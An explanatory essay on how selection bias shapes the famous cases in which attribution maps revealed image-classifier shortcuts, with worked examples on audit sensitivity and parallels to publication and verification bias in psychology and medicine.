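# Selection bias in the published cases where attribution maps exposed a model's shortcut

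## What attribution maps show and what counts as a shortcut

Attribution methods take a single output of a machine-learning model and score how much each part of the input contributed to it. The scores, drawn over the input as a picture, form an attribution map, also called a heatmap or saliency map. Researchers use these maps to check whether a model has learned its task or relies on a shortcut, an accidental pattern in its training data. The usual evidence that this check works is a handful of discoveries: a source tag on horse photographs, rulers beside skin lesions, and metal tokens on chest X-rays. Clark, Oliveira and colleagues (2026), in *Feature salience*, cite the horse photographs as a prominent example and argue that successes of this kind need a second look. Each discovery shows that a map can expose a cue of that kind, but not how many other cues the maps missed. The cues in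 these well-known cases were also visible, confined to one place and easy to name in everyday words, so the cases leave open whether maps would expose shortcuts that lack these features.

### How an attribution map is made

An image classifier turns pixel values into a score for each class. *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks* (Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman, 2013) described the simplest map, which shows the gradient of one class score with respect to each pixel, or how fast the score would change if that pixel changed slightly. Pixels with large gradients appear bright. The idea comes from linear models, where the score is a weighted sum of the pixels and a pixel with a large weight is important. A deep network is not linear, but near any one image a linear function approximates it, and the gradient gives that function's weights.

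A score can depend on a feature without responding to small changes in it. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) gives the example of a function of one variable that rises from 0 to 1 as x goes from 0 to 1, then stays flat. At x = 2 the gradient is zero, so a gradient map assigns x zero attribution, even though x alone raised the output from 0 to 1.

Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) divides up the output itself. Bach, Binder and colleagues (2015) introduced it in *On Pixel-Wise Explanations for Non-Linear Classifier Decisions by Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation*. The procedure starts at the end of the network, where the whole output f(x) counts as "relevance", and works backwards one layer at a time. Each neuron's relevance goes to the neurons that fed it, in proportion to what each of them contributed. If neuron i contributed z_ij to neuron j,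 then neuron i receives

R_i = Σ_j (z_ij / Σ_k z_kj) · R_j

and the process ends at the pixels. No step adds or loses relevance, so the pixel scores sum to the output: Σ R_p = f(x). This is the conservation rule. A positive score stands for evidence in favour of the class and a negative score for evidence against it. Bach and colleagues warned that conservation alone guarantees neither a unique answer nor a meaningful one. They constructed a formula that obeys the rule and still gives every input the same sign as the output, so that evidence against the prediction can never appear.

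Four other methods come up often. Integrated gradients, from Sundararajan and colleagues, adds up the gradients along a straight line from a neutral baseline, such as a black image, to the input. SHAP, from *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* by Lundberg and Lee (2017), scores each feature by how much the model's expected output changes when that feature's value becomes known, averaged over every order in which the features could become known. LIME, from *Why Should I Trust You?* by Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), greys out random patches of an image or drops words from a text, records the model's outputs, and fits a weighted sum to the results. Grad-CAM, from the 2016 paper of that name by Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues, uses a late layer of the network to produce a coarse map of the regions that raise the class score. In two common networks, the map is 14 by 14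 cells.

An invented example shows how these scores behave. A linear model scores photographs for the label "cow" from three numbers between 0 and 1: how well an outline in the picture matches a cow, how much of the picture is sand, and how much is grass. The score is 2 × outline − 1 × sand + 3 × grass. The calculation for one photograph of a cow in a meadow is shown below.

| Feature | Weight | Value in this photograph | Average in training data | Weight × value | Weight × (value − average) |
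|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outline | 2 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1.0 | 0 |
| Sand | −1 | 0.1 | 0.2 | −0.1 | 0.1 |
| Grass | 3 | 0.8 | 0.4 | 2.4 | 1.2 |
| Sum | | | | 3.3 | 1.3 |

The gradient is the column of weights, which is the same for every photograph. LRP gives weight × value, as does integrated gradients with an all-zero baseline, and these scores sum to the output of 3.3. SHAP, with the features treated as independent, gives the last column, which sums to the difference between 3.3 and the model's average output of 2.0. Both columns are correct, but the outline scores 1.0 under LRP and 0 under SHAP because its value is exactly average, and sand changes sign because this picture has less of it than average.

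Here every method ranks grass first. The methods disagree when the cow is on a beach (outline 0.5, sand 0.8, no grass). The score drops to 0.2, mainly because there is no grass. SHAP gives grass −1.2, but LRP gives it exactly zero, so an auditor who saw only LRP scores for beach photographs would see no sign that the model depends on grass.

Sarpong and Commey (2026) explain in *Local Additive Feature Attribution* that every method of this type builds in an assumption about what to compare the input with or how to share out the credit. They cite a comparison of six methods on four tasks in which the median rank correlation between two explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5, where 1 would mean the same ordering of features. They also distinguish attribution from causal effect. Without further assumptions, an attribution score can't be used to predict what the model would do if the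 feature were removed.

### Shortcuts, and why test accuracy misses them

*Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) defines shortcuts as decision rules that do well on standard benchmarks but fail under more demanding conditions. For an audit, it is more convenient to call the cue behind the rule the shortcut. In this sense, a shortcut is a cue that the model relies on and that predicts the label in the training data but has no proper connection with the task. Grass is a common example, because a classifier trained on cows in meadows may fail on a cow at the seaside.

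Each clause of that definition needs its own evidence. Anyone can count how often grass and cows occur together in the data. An attribution map provides evidence about the last clause, whether the model relies on the grass. No score measures whether the connection is proper. People have to judge that, and Geirhos and colleagues concede that the intended solution depends on who is judging. So even with a perfect map, a reader has to recognise that the highlighted feature is out of place.

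Writers often call this behaviour the Clever Hans effect, after a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was watching its trainer's reactions. *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn* (Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues, 2019) uses the name for models that get the right answer from a spurious correlation.

Ordinary testing is poor at catching such models. Developers usually shuffle one collection of data, train on most of it and test on the rest, so any accidental link between a cue and a label appears in both parts. Geirhos and colleagues demonstrate this with a small network trained to tell stars from moons in pictures where the stars were always at the top right or bottom left and the moons in the other two corners. The network did very well on new pictures with the same arrangement, but its accuracy fell to chance when the shapes appeared elsewhere,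 because it had learned their positions. A rule based on shape or on the number of white pixels would have scored just as well on the original test.

The same thing happens with real text. Ribeiro and colleagues trained a classifier to separate newsgroup posts about Christianity from posts about atheism, and it got 94.0% right on held-out posts. It relied on words from the message headers. "Posting", for instance, appeared in 22% of the training examples, and 99% of those were in the atheism class. They then ran an external test, which uses data from a source that supplied no training data. On web pages about the two subjects, accuracy fell to 57.3%. A second version, trained after they had removed many such words, got 88.6% on the newsgroup posts and 69.0% on the web pages, so choosing between the two by accuracy on held-out posts would have favored the one that did worse on the external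 test.

A shortcut can raise a model's test score when the test data have the same imbalance as the training data. Clark and colleagues trained networks on photographs of cats and dogs after stamping a translucent watermark on 80% of the dogs and 20% of the cats. They measured performance by the area under the ROC curve, the chance that a model ranks a random dog as more dog-like than a random cat. The networks scored 0.92 on test photographs with the same imbalance and 0.79 when half of each class carried the watermark. Networks trained with the watermark on half of each class scored 0.89 on both tests.

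An external test can therefore reveal that something is wrong if the new data lack the cue, but it does not identify the cue, which is what attribution is supposed to do.

### Kinds of shortcut

How much an attribution map helps should depend on whether the cue is localized or distributed. A localized cue occupies a small region of the input, as a ruler does in a photograph of skin, while a distributed cue covers most of it. Ribeiro and colleagues give an example of a distributed cue that their own method, LIME, cannot handle. If a model labels sepia-toned pictures "retro", LIME cannot explain the label by the presence or absence of patches, because every patch is sepia. Methods that score single pixels have a related difficulty. An image of 224 by 224 pixels has about 50,000 of them, and when a fixed total of attribution is spread over them all, no region stands out.

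Some cues can also be named on sight, while others lie in what the input means. If a map highlights a metal token on an X-ray, a reader can identify the cue without further interpretation. A semantic cue has no fixed set of pixels or words. Geirhos and colleagues describe a hiring tool at Amazon that favoured men. Removing applicants' names did not help, because the model could infer gender from other details, such as the name of an all-woman college. A map for that tool might well highlight the college, but the word "gender" would not be on the page, and a reader could conclude that the model was sensibly using education.

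The last distinction is between known shortcuts and unknown ones, which the auditor has not thought of before looking. An auditor who knows that newsgroup posts carry headers can suspect the headers and check them directly. Lapuschkin and colleagues found an unknown shortcut in a network that recognised aeroplanes partly by the padding at the edges of the image, which was added only because the network required square images. They missed it when they inspected maps for all 20 classes by hand, and noticed it only after a program sorted the maps into groups. The padding was easy to see in the images, so a cue can be visible and still be hard to find.

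In *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) tested explanation methods, including attribution, on models they had made dependent on a chosen artifact. The methods were ineffective when the user did not know what the artifact was, especially when it was something like a blurred background. This suggests that success in exposing a tag or a ruler may not carry over to other shortcuts.

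### What people use the maps for

In the well-known cases, attribution maps were used for discovery. An auditor looks through maps with no particular suspicion, notices something odd, and then runs a confirmation test. This test doesn't use the map. The auditor removes the cue, or adds it to other inputs, and sees whether the prediction changes. A misleading map does limited harm here because the test will expose it. One success shows that discovery is possible, but we can't tell how likely it is without also counting the failures.

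Confirming a suspicion is easier for the auditor, who already knows where to look, but it depends more on the accuracy of the scores, because a high score on the suspected cue has to mean that the model relies on it. Adebayo and colleagues found that attribution methods can give false alarms, pointing to a spurious cue in models that do not depend on it. A high score can also fall on a suppressor, a feature that carries no information about the label but helps the model cancel noise in other features. If a suspected cue is easy to edit, the confirmation test is better evidence than the map, which adds little.

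The most demanding use of attribution maps is to certify that a model has no shortcut. This use is tempting because people who inspect maps usually want to know whether they can trust the model. Selvaraju and colleagues offer Grad-CAM as a way both to find bias in datasets and to help establish trust. Ribeiro and colleagues show that a network called an acoustic guitar electric mainly because of the fretboard. They conclude that this explanation increases trust in the classifier even though the answer was wrong, because the model was not behaving unreasonably. That may be fair for the one picture, but extending it to the whole model assumes that any shortcut would have shown up in the explanation.

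An attribution audit inspects maps for signs of shortcuts, and it counts as clean when it reports none, whether or not one exists. How much reassurance a clean audit gives depends on the method's sensitivity, which is the share of models with a shortcut that the audit correctly flags. Nobody can estimate sensitivity from the horse photographs, the rulers and the X-ray tokens, or from any number of similar finds, because they exclude the models whose shortcuts went unnoticed.

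## How a record made of discoveries can mislead

A shortcut becomes a famous case only if an attribution map shows it, an auditor recognizes that it is irrelevant to the task, a test confirms it, the auditors publish it, and other writers retell the story. Some shortcuts pass these five stages far more easily than others, so the famous cases may differ a good deal from the shortcuts that models actually have.

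### From a shortcut to a famous case

Attribution maps show a cue most clearly when it covers few pixels and stays in one place. Lapuschkin and colleagues found the source tag while comparing a deep network with an older type of model, a Fisher vector classifier, on PASCAL VOC, a standard collection of labelled photographs. The older model's maps had a bright patch in the lower left corner of some horse pictures, where the tag was. Because the tag stayed along the bottom edge, the patch was still visible when the researchers averaged the maps for the whole class.

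Attribution maps are much less likely to expose a shortcut when people cannot see the cue it relies on. Most analyses of these maps go image by image and assume that a human could see the cue, according to *Localising Shortcut Learning in Pixel Space via Ordinal Scoring Correlations* (2025). But models can predict a patient's sex from chest X-rays or brain scans in which people see no sign of it. If a diagnostic model used sex as a shortcut, its map might highlight part of the chest, but the reader would see nothing unusual there.

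Even a visible cue has to look out of place before an auditor will count it as a shortcut. The classifier that relied on the copyright tag in horse pictures also recognised boats by the water at the bottom of the picture and aeroplanes partly by the sky. When Lapuschkin and colleagues gave it a picture of a shipwreck on land, it classified it as an aeroplane. It relied on water in almost all the boat pictures, whereas only about a fifth of the horse pictures had the tag, so water was the bigger problem as a share of its class. But a reader can more easily accept water as sensible context for a boat than a copyright notice as context for a horse.

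A suspected shortcut is easiest to confirm when the auditor can remove the cue. The older classifier no longer recognised a horse when the tag was edited out of the picture, and it labelled a sports car "horse" when the tag was pasted in. Water is harder to remove because much of the picture has to be repainted, and the repainting itself might change the prediction. Brightness is easy to change, but the change affects every other feature the model might be using. A semantic cue may not correspond to anything that can be cut out. Šekrst and Geld (2026) argue in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* that a check on an explanation must be able to refute it. Researchers who hold to that standard may not report a suspicion they cannot test, even if it is right.

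When researchers publish, they choose which discoveries to write up and which maps to print. Leavitt and Morcos (2020), in *Towards falsifiable interpretability research*, warn that visual inspection can lead researchers to pick examples that overstate a feature, intentionally or not. A bright patch over a tag makes a more persuasive figure than a faint tint over the whole picture.

Later papers on other topics tend to retell the discoveries with small slips that make them look larger or more spontaneous than they were. Šekrst and Geld write that the classifier identified horses "almost perfectly" because many of the horse pictures had the tag. In the original, about 20% of them had it, and the model's average precision for horses was 80%. *Aggregating Local Saliency Maps for Semi-Global Explainable Image Classification* (2025) puts the watermark on about 20% of the images in the dataset,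 when the figure applied only to pictures of horses. Delzer and Bender (2026), in *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans*, write that audits have "repeatedly uncovered" hidden failures, and soon afterwards list two popular examples of spurious correlations, the horse tag and a classifier that recognised wolves by the snow behind them. Neither they nor Lapuschkin and colleagues mention that the researchers who made the wolf classifier had trained it badly on purpose, to see whether people would notice.

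### A worked example

A hypothetical example shows how much this selection can distort the record. Suppose auditors inspect 1,000 models, of which 200 rely on a localized cue, 200 rely on a distributed or semantic cue, and 600 use no shortcut. The auditors find the shortcut in 60% of the models with a localized cue and 5% of those with a distributed or semantic one. Every find passes its confirmation test, and the auditors publish half of them.

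The audits then uncover 120 shortcuts that rely on localized cues and 10 of the other kind, and the published record contains 60 and 5 of these, respectively. Localized cues make up 92% of the published record (60 of 65) but only half of all the shortcuts.

This gap can arise without an extreme bias at any single stage. If display and recognition each pass about 77% of the localized cues, 60% pass both. If each passes about 22% of the other cues, 5% pass both. The example also assumes that auditors publish both kinds of find at the same rate. If they published 60% of the localized finds and 20% of the others, the record would hold 72 localized finds and 2 others, and the localized share would be 97%.

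A reader of the literature sees only the published cases. Their number is the product of three unknowns: how many models rely on the cue, how often audits catch it, and how often auditors publish what they catch. Very different combinations of these can produce the same number of published cases. In each row below, auditors publish half of the cases they find.

| Assumption | Models with a localized cue | Share caught | Models with a distributed or semantic cue | Share caught | Published cases |
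|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original example | 200 | 60% | 200 | 5% | 60 and 5 |
| Localized cues twice as common | 400 | 30% | 200 | 5% | 60 and 5 |
| Other cues rare, both kinds equally easy to catch | 240 | 50% | 20 | 50% | 60 and 5 |

The second row has half the sensitivity to localized cues but the same 60 published cases, so sensitivity cannot be calculated from the published record. In the third row, the maps catch both kinds of cue equally well, and the record is full of localized cues because the other kind hardly ever occurs. Critics of attribution therefore cannot treat a literature full of tags and rulers as proof that maps fail on blur or brightness. Collecting more such cases would not help to choose between the rows. That requires knowing how many of the audited models had each kind of shortcut. Experimenters know this when they plant the shortcuts themselves, as Adebayo and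 colleagues did to test detection.

### What a clean audit would mean

The same assumptions show how much a clean audit should reassure a developer. With no false alarms, 870 of the 1,000 audits are clean. Of the models with clean audits, 80 rely on a localized cue that the audit missed, and 190 rely on a distributed or semantic cue that it missed. A clean result therefore lowers the probability of a localized cue from 20% to about 9%, but raises the probability of a distributed or semantic cue from 20% to about 22%.

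The rise looks odd, but it follows from the arithmetic. The audits remove 13% of all the models from the clean group and only 5% of those with a distributed or semantic cue, so these models make up a larger share of what remains. In general,

P(cue | clean) = P(cue) × (1 − sensitivity to that cue) / (1 − share of all models flagged)

and a clean audit makes a cue more likely whenever the sensitivity to it is lower than the share of all models that the audits flag. For the distributed and semantic cues, the calculation is 20% × 0.95 / 0.87.

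Now suppose the audits also wrongly flag 10% of the 600 sound models. That adds 60 flags, for a total of 190, so almost a third of the flags are wrong. The clean group shrinks to 810 models.

| | Before the audit | After a clean audit, no false alarms | After a clean audit, 10% false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Localized cue | 20% | 9.2% | 9.9% |
| Distributed or semantic cue | 20% | 21.8% | 23.5% |
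| No shortcut | 60% | 69.0% | 66.7% |

False alarms make a clean result slightly less reassuring because they remove sound models from the clean group. If auditors run confirmation tests on all 190 suspicions and return the 60 sound models to that group, the figures go back to those in the middle column. If they skip the tests and publish half of the flags as before, the record will hold 95 cases, including 30 in which the model does not rely on the cue.

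### The same problems in psychology and medicine

Psychologists have long worried about unpublished results. *The "file drawer problem" and tolerance for null results* (Rosenthal, 1979) points out that nobody can tell how many studies have gone unreported. In the extreme case, none of the effects under study are real, and the journals are filled with the roughly 5% of studies that reach the usual threshold of statistical significance by chance, while the other 95% stay in file drawers.

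Rosenthal proposed limiting the uncertainty by calculating how many unseen null results it would take to overturn a published finding. According to *COMMON MISTEAKS*, an online guide to statistical errors, Scargle later objected that the method ignores the bias in the file drawer itself. Studies go unpublished partly because of their results, so their effects need not average out to zero.

Attribution cases are more trustworthy than the studies in Rosenthal's extreme case, because a shortcut that has passed a good confirmation test is real however many clean audits go unpublished. But readers can't tell how many audits were attempted. Clean audits are also easier to lose than null results in psychology. An experiment that fails to reach significance is still a finished study, whereas someone who looks through fifty maps and sees nothing odd may not think of that as a result. *Rigorous Interpretation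 Is a Form of Evaluation* (2026) discusses Leavitt and Morcos's complaint that heatmaps often serve as descriptive aids rather than testable claims. It adds that a falsifiable claim about a model's faults would need clear criteria for success or failure. An audit without such criteria has no failure to report, because no outcome would count as one.

Machine learning researchers, like those in other fields, tend to leave negative results unpublished. *Weak baselines and reporting biases lead to overoptimism in machine learning* (2024) examined a random sample of papers on using machine learning to solve partial differential equations, which describe things like fluid flow. Of 232 abstracts that mentioned experimental results, 220 gave only positive ones, 12 gave both kinds, and none gave only negative ones. These figures can't show how many attribution audits go unpublished, because they come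 from a different field and an abstract may omit failures that the paper reports.

Research on diagnostic tests deals with a second problem, which Begg and Greenes named verification bias in 1983. Researchers measure a test's accuracy by comparing it with a more reliable reference, such as a biopsy, but often only the patients with a positive result get the reference test. *Statistical methods to correct for verification bias in diagnostic studies are inadequate* gives the example of prostate cancer screening. Doctors recommend a biopsy only to men whose level of PSA, a blood protein, is above a threshold such as 4 ng/ml, so there is little information about cancers in men below it. According to *Diagnostic Accuracy Studies in Radiology*, verifying only the positives overstates sensitivity and understates specificity, the share of healthy people whom the test clears. *Bayesian Methods for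 Medical Test Accuracy* reports that one review of 112 studies in major medical journals found verification bias in 54% of them.

The confirmation test in an attribution audit corresponds to the biopsy, and auditors usually run it on cues that a map has already highlighted. In the example with false alarms, they would test 190 models, confirming shortcuts in 130 and ruling them out in 60. Someone who saw only these models would count no missed shortcuts and estimate sensitivity at 100%, although the audits caught 130 of 400 shortcuts, or about 33%. They would also estimate specificity at zero instead of the true 90%, because every sound model among the 190 had set off an alarm.

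Begg and Greenes also proposed a correction, which uses the patients who tested negative and had the reference test anyway. In the example without false alarms, investigators would choose 87 of the 870 clean models at random and examine them by some other means. They could expect to find about 8 with a localized cue and 19 with a distributed or semantic one. Multiplying by ten gives 80 and 190, from which they would recover the true sensitivities of 60% and 5%. But the estimate is imprecise. A sample with 5 localized-cue models would give a sensitivity of 71% for those cues, and one with 11 would give 52%. In medicine, the simulation study that supplied the PSA example found such corrections inadequate when there are few false negatives.

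A more basic difficulty with models is that a confirmation test requires a suspected shortcut. If an audit finds none, the investigators don't know what to remove from the images. When patients haven't had a reference test, medical researchers sometimes wait to see whether signs of the disease appear. In a study of lung scans for pulmonary embolism, only 57 of the 131 patients with normal or nearly normal scans had the reference test, an angiogram. For the other 74, the researchers relied on whether evidence of an embolism appeared later. An external test could serve a similar purpose for a model, because it doesn't require a suspected shortcut.

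Verifying every model would still leave spectrum bias. Ransohoff and Feinstein observed in 1978 that studies can misrepresent how a test will perform in practice if they include too narrow a range of people with or without the disease. If a scan found most large tumours but missed most small ones, a study of patients with advanced cancer would overstate how well it works for screening. Similarly, suppose someone tests an attribution method on 65 models chosen to resemble the published record in the example, 60 with localized cues and 5 with others. Its average sensitivity would be about 56%, compared with 33% across all 400 models with shortcuts, only because the mix of cues is different.

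### What selected cases still prove

A confirmed case proves that something can happen, however many failures went unreported. The horse tag case proves that a model with excellent test results can rely on an irrelevant mark, and that an attribution map can lead people to it. PASCAL VOC had been in use for almost a decade before anyone noticed the tags. The boat case shows that maps can also expose reliance on a broad stretch of background. Neither case is evidence that maps can expose reliance on blur or brightness.

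Defenders of attribution can reply that these cases were only meant as existence proofs, so it is unfair to complain that they don't measure sensitivity. The reply works well for the chest X-rays. Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018), in *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, used 158,323 radiographs to measure how well networks generalized across three hospital systems. Later writers are responsible if they treat the paper as a test of attribution. Leavitt and Morcos, despite their criticisms, also accept that an interpretability method can suggest a hypothesis for other methods to test, as the map that led to the cut-and-paste experiments with the tag did.

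The reply works less well for Lapuschkin and colleagues, whose wording is inconsistent. They call their examples "showcases", which suits an existence proof, and they admit that having experts go through individual maps is laborious and does not scale. But they also conclude that interpretability offers "a very effective way of assessing the validity and dependability" of AI systems. To support that general claim, they would need to know how many shortcuts the method misses.

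They go further about the decade in which nobody noticed the tags, calling it "clear evidence that model analysis from observations does not work". One miss shows only that a method can fail. By the same standard, inspecting maps by hand does not work either, because it missed the aeroplane padding. From that miss they drew a milder conclusion, that automated analysis of the maps is powerful.

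## The well-known cases and what attribution contributed to each

Writers often cite six cases to argue that attribution maps expose shortcuts. The cues are a source tag on horse photographs, padding around photographs of aeroplanes, snow behind wolves, rulers beside skin lesions, metal tokens on chest X-rays, and markers on X-rays of COVID-19 patients. In the original reports, maps led researchers to an unsuspected cue in only two cases, the tag and the padding, and largely the same group found both. The researchers who built the wolf classifier deliberately introduced the snow cue, and the usual account of the rulers does not involve a map. In both X-ray studies, the researchers had good reason to suspect a shortcut before they looked at a map.

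### Where a map came first

Bach, Montavon and colleagues (2015), in *Analyzing Classifiers*, described the horse tag four years before Lapuschkin and colleagues published their longer account of it. They wanted to know how far two kinds of classifier use the surroundings of an object to recognise it, and to detect possible flaws and biases in the data. One was the Fisher vector classifier, which summarises the statistics of many small patches in a picture and scores the summary with a weighted sum. The other was a deep network that had learned from ImageNet, a much larger collection of photographs, before it trained on PASCAL VOC. Average precision, which measures how well a model ranks pictures of a class above all the others, gave these results:

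| Class | Fisher vector classifier | Deep network |
|---|---|---|
| Sheep | 49.6% | 74.0% |
| Boat | 70.9% | 77.2% |
| Aeroplane | 79.1% | 88.1% |
| Horse | 80.5% | 81.6% |
| Mean of all 20 classes | 60.0% | 72.1% |

The deep network was far better than the Fisher vector classifier at recognizing sheep but barely better at recognizing horses. Bach and colleagues compared LRP maps to find out whether the similar scores on horses meant that the two models had learned equally good features. On one horse picture, the deep network's map highlighted the horse. The Fisher vector classifier's map put almost all the relevance in the bottom left corner, and when the researchers looked closely there, they found a copyright tag.

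Here the map did everything its defenders credit it with. It showed where to look, when nobody had suspected the tag and the test scores had not revealed it. A map might highlight a tag simply because the tag stands out in the picture, a possibility that a 2026 watermark experiment tests directly. The comparison between the models was evidence against that explanation, because the deep network's map did not highlight the same tag. The group used different versions of LRP's sharing rule for the two models, so the comparison isn't perfectly clean, but it was still a good reason to run a confirmation test.

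The 2015 test was to remove the tag and redraw the maps. The Fisher vector classifier's map changed completely, while the deep network's hardly changed. This compares one map with another, so it need not convince someone who doubts the maps. Lapuschkin and colleagues later reported the predictions themselves, including the sports car whose predicted class changed to "horse" when they added the tag. They also compared tagged and untagged horse pictures across the test set. The Fisher vector classifier recognised a much larger share of the tagged ones, whereas the tag made little difference to the deep network.

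The edited pictures and the comparison across the test set together leave little doubt that the classifier relied on the tag, because each makes up for the other's weakness. The researchers chose which edited pictures to print, so these can't show how general the effect is. The comparison covers every horse in the test set, but the tagged photographs all came from one online collection and may resemble each other in other ways.

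It is less clear how much of the classifier's 80.5% score came from the tag. Only about a fifth of the horse pictures had one, so the classifier must have had other ways to recognise the rest. When Lapuschkin and colleagues sorted its maps into groups, they found four patterns: a horse with its rider, a tag in a portrait picture, a tag in a landscape picture, and the hurdles and other equipment of show jumping. Hurdles are also a poor basis for recognising horses, though a reader who saw them highlighted might not object. Measuring the tag's contribution would require retraining the classifier on pictures without the tag and comparing the scores.

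It is also unclear why only one of the two models learned the tag. Lapuschkin and colleagues point out that the Fisher vector classifier divides each picture into areas and learns separate weights for each, so it can easily give weight to a corner. The deep network had already been trained on zebras and sorrel horses in ImageNet, so it had less need of the tag to recognize horses. Resolution may also have mattered, because the Fisher vector classifier worked on pictures up to 480 pixels long and the network on crops of 227 by 227, in which a small line of text would be harder to detect. The published tests don't separate these explanations.

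Bach and colleagues also tried to put a number on how much each model used context. They divided the average relevance of the pixels outside an object's bounding box, the rectangle drawn around it by hand, by the average relevance of the pixels inside:

μ = (mean relevance outside the box) / (mean relevance inside the box)

A high μ means that the model relies heavily on the background. For the Fisher vector classifier, μ was especially high for boats and aeroplanes, which fits the classifier's reliance on water and sky. μ is much less suited to detecting small cues. Suppose a picture has 100,000 pixels, the box around the horse covers 40,000 of them, and a tag outside the box gets 60% of the relevance. Then μ = (0.6 / 60,000) / (0.4 / 40,000) = 1, the same as if the relevance were spread evenly over the picture. An auditor would have to look at the map to notice the tag.

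Aeroplanes were among the deep network's classes with the lowest μ. Bach and colleagues concluded that deep networks base their decisions on the object and ignore its context. They recommended using maps to verify that a classifier relies on the right features. Lapuschkin and colleagues later found the padding shortcut in the same network's aeroplane class.

The group shrank each photograph to 256 pixels on its longer side, then made it square by repeating the pixels at its edges. They cropped the result to 227 by 227 pixels. A landscape photograph of an aeroplane in a clear sky therefore gained strips of plain blue at the top and bottom, and the network learned to use such strips as evidence of an aeroplane.

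A method that Lapuschkin and colleagues call spectral relevance analysis (SpRAy) revealed this after the measure of context and inspection of the maps by hand had not. SpRAy computes an LRP map for every test picture in a class, shrinks each map to a 20-by-20 grid, and links it to the maps that resemble it most. It then looks for groups of maps with few or no links between them.

The method uses a matrix L = D − W. The entry w_ij of W is 1 if maps i and j are linked and 0 if they are not, and the diagonal of D lists how many links each map has. The number of zero eigenvalues of L equals the number of groups with no links between them. For example, four maps linked in two separate pairs give the eigenvalues 0, 0, 2 and 2. Adding one link between the pairs changes the eigenvalues to 0, 0.59, 2 and 3.41. Real groups usually have a few links between them, so the researchers looked for eigenvalues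 close to zero followed by a jump. They used a rescaled version of L, which allows comparisons between classes with different numbers of pictures.

SpRAy separated out a small group of the deep network's aeroplane maps that had bright top and bottom edges. A person still had to look at this group and work out that the edges were padding. The pattern was easy to overlook in a single picture, and SpRAy made it obvious by putting similar maps side by side.

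For the confirmation test, Lapuschkin and colleagues made the pictures square in five other ways. They mirrored the edge, cropped the picture, or filled the gap with sky blue, a random colour or random noise. All five lowered the average "aeroplane" score on aeroplane pictures. Noise lowered it most, and sky blue lowered it less than cropping or random colours did. The result for noise would prove little by itself, since a strange border might disrupt the network's output for other reasons. Plain padding of a suitable colour also raised the aeroplane score of pictures with no aeroplane in them. This effect was stronger in the roughly 3,800 landscape pictures, padded above and below, than in the roughly 900 portrait pictures, padded at the sides. The bright strips in the aeroplane maps were also mainly at the top and bottom.

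These experiments show that the network used the padding, but they measured average changes in score, which don't show how often the padding determined the answer. Lapuschkin and colleagues thought the network did not depend mainly on the padding, because μ was low for aeroplanes. This argument is weak because the same measure had failed to reveal the cue. They also warned that a camera pointed at the sky might produce many false reports of aeroplanes, which is plausible but would need testing.

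The most convincing discovery made with attribution therefore follows a documented miss. Experts in the method, who knew from the horse tag what a shortcut could look like, examined the network's maps and judged it the sounder of the two models. The later find is also limited evidence about other kinds of cue, because both the tag and the padding stay in roughly the same place from picture to picture, which suits a program that compares maps cell by cell. A cue that moved around might not produce a group of similar maps.

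### Snow and rulers

Ribeiro and colleagues deliberately built a bad wolf classifier. They hand-picked 20 training photographs in which every wolf had snow behind it and no husky did, then trained a logistic regression classifier on features from an early layer of a large network. On 60 further photographs, it predicted "wolf" whenever there was snow or a light background at the bottom, regardless of the animal's colour, position or pose.

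The snow case is an experiment with a planted shortcut and belongs with other such experiments. The researchers made the link between wolves and snow perfect in the training data, but retellings tend to make it look like an accident. For example, HealthExec, a trade publication, describes an algorithm whose training data pictured wolves in snow "more frequently" than huskies.

The participants were 27 graduate students who had taken at least one machine learning course. Each saw ten photographs with the classifier's predictions, eight right and two wrong. The classifier had mistaken a wolf without snow for a husky and a husky in snow for a wolf. The students said whether they trusted the algorithm to work well in the real world, why, and how they thought it told the animals apart. They then saw the same photographs with LIME explanations and answered again. Three independent evaluators read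 the answers and decided by majority whether each student had mentioned snow or the background.

| | Before the explanations | After the explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Trusted the classifier | 10 of 27 | 3 of 27 |
| Mentioned snow or the background | 12 of 27 | 25 of 27 |

The number of students who named snow as the cue more than doubled, which is a large effect for ten pictures. But 12 students had already suggested it before seeing any explanations. The model's two errors were strong hints because they were the only pictures in which snow and species didn't match, and snow is easy to see in a photograph. The study shows that LIME helped people notice a visible cue that many of them could find without it.

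Some of the improvement may also have come from a second look, because every student answered the same questions about the same pictures twice and no comparison group did so without seeing explanations. The students also never saw explanations of a classifier without a shortcut, so the study doesn't show how often they would have suspected one. If most of them had distrusted that model too, the fall in trust from 10 students to 3 would reflect their general caution more than their ability to recognise a bad model. Ribeiro and colleagues acknowledge that the sample was small.

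The evidence for the ruler case is much thinner. Writers usually trace it to *Automated Classification of Skin Lesions* (Narla, Kuprel and colleagues, 2018), a short reply to two letters about the promise and pitfalls of diagnosing skin lesions by computer. Three of its five authors had worked on the widely discussed skin cancer classifier presented in *Dermatologist–level classification of skin cancer with deep neural networks* (Esteva, Kuprel and colleagues, 2017). In the usual account, photographs of malignant lesions in the training data were more likely to include a ruler, and the algorithm became more likely to call a lesion malignant when the photograph contained one.

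That account doesn't explain how anyone noticed the effect or mention an attribution map. The abstract of the reply mentions neither rulers nor maps. Later versions sound more definite. Physics World's *deep learning for disease diagnosis confounded by image labels* describes a network that "was discovered to actually be looking for the presence of a ruler", which could easily suggest that someone had seen the ruler highlighted on a map. But people could also have noticed the effect by comparing the algorithm's answers on photographs with and without a ruler.

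If they did notice it that way, the comparison would not be enough to show that the algorithm relied on rulers. Suppose 60 of 100 photographs with a ruler show a malignant lesion, and 20 of 100 without one do. A perfect classifier that ignored rulers would still call 60% of the ruler photographs malignant and 20% of the others, because those are the actual rates of malignancy in the two groups.

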